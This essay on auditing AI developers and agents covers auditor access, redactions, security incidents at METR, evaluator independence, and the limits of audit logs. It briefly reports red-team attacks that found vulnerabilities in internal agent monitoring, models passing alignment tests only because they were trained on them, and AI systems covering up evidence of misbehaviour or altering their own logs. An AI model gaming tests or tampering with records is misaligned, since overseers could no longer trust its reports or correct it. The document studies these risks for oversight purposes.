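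Companies have begun to give auditors more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised in September.

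Short visits can also produce useful findings. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and that two evaluators later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities and cost little compared with training a model.

### Confidentiality and security

An evaluator with deeper access may be less free to publish what she finds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up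 its competitors.

That is a legitimate reason, since few companies would open their training records to an evaluator who might publish them. But the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who cannot see it have to trust METR's judgement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every confidential audit should disclose at least this much, so that readers can discount conclusions that rest on evidence they cannot check.

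Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Its published safeguards include central log monitoring and security tests at least once a year (METR, 2026). A company can reduce the risk further by letting evaluators study the weights on its own machines, so that they don't take a copy away. However, the company then controls the tools and can watch what the evaluators look at.

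An auditor's access should depend on the claim being audited. An auditor checking whether a refund issued by an agent followed the policy needs the record of that run and a test copy of the agent. An auditor checking a claim that an unreleased model has no dangerous aims has good reason to ask for checkpoints, training records and time with the developer's staff.

### When there is no rule to check

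The retailer's auditor could begin with four written rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standard claims that others could check and there is no settled way to measure the risk. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

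Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or falsify. An auditor can test the claim "Our monitoring covers every internal agent" by looking for an agent that isn't covered. "Our model is safe" gives her no specific criterion for judging compliance, however much access she has. Developers may choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators should also be able to name missing claims.

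### Who chooses and pays the auditor

According to Anthropic, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been criticised for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

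Staffing is the easiest of these problems to solve, and METR says it raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in six months. METR has also published reports of weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, which is some evidence that social ties do not prevent criticism, though we don't know what an evaluator without such ties would have found. Revocable access is the more serious problem, because an evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if the company never makes a threat.

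A contract could set in advance how long the auditor has access and require the company to explain publicly if that access ends early. It could also let the auditor choose which runs to examine. If the retailer picked the 300 refunds, even a perfect result would reveal little about the others.

### Good records of bad conduct

The Auditability Card describes the evidence available about an agent, but a regulator or buyer in a hurry may take it for a certificate of good behaviour. A retailer could answer all six of the card's questions well, keep a signed log of every step and still overpay its customers every day. A regulator or buyer could also wrongly conclude that a carefully logged agent behaves worse than others, because it will have more recorded violations than one whose operator logs little.

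Clerks who must approve every large refund may click "approve" without reading the request, and this becomes more likely once they are rewarded for producing the audit file. The log then shows an approval for each refund, so an auditor can check whether the rule was followed, but the approval no longer serves its purpose. An auditor can look for this by measuring how long each approval took, or by inserting a few wrong refunds in a test to see whether clerks reject them.

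A capable agent may also interfere with the file. METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect their observability tools as carefully as any security system. If an agent can write to its own log, an auditor should be suspicious of a record with no gaps and compare it with evidence the agent could not access.
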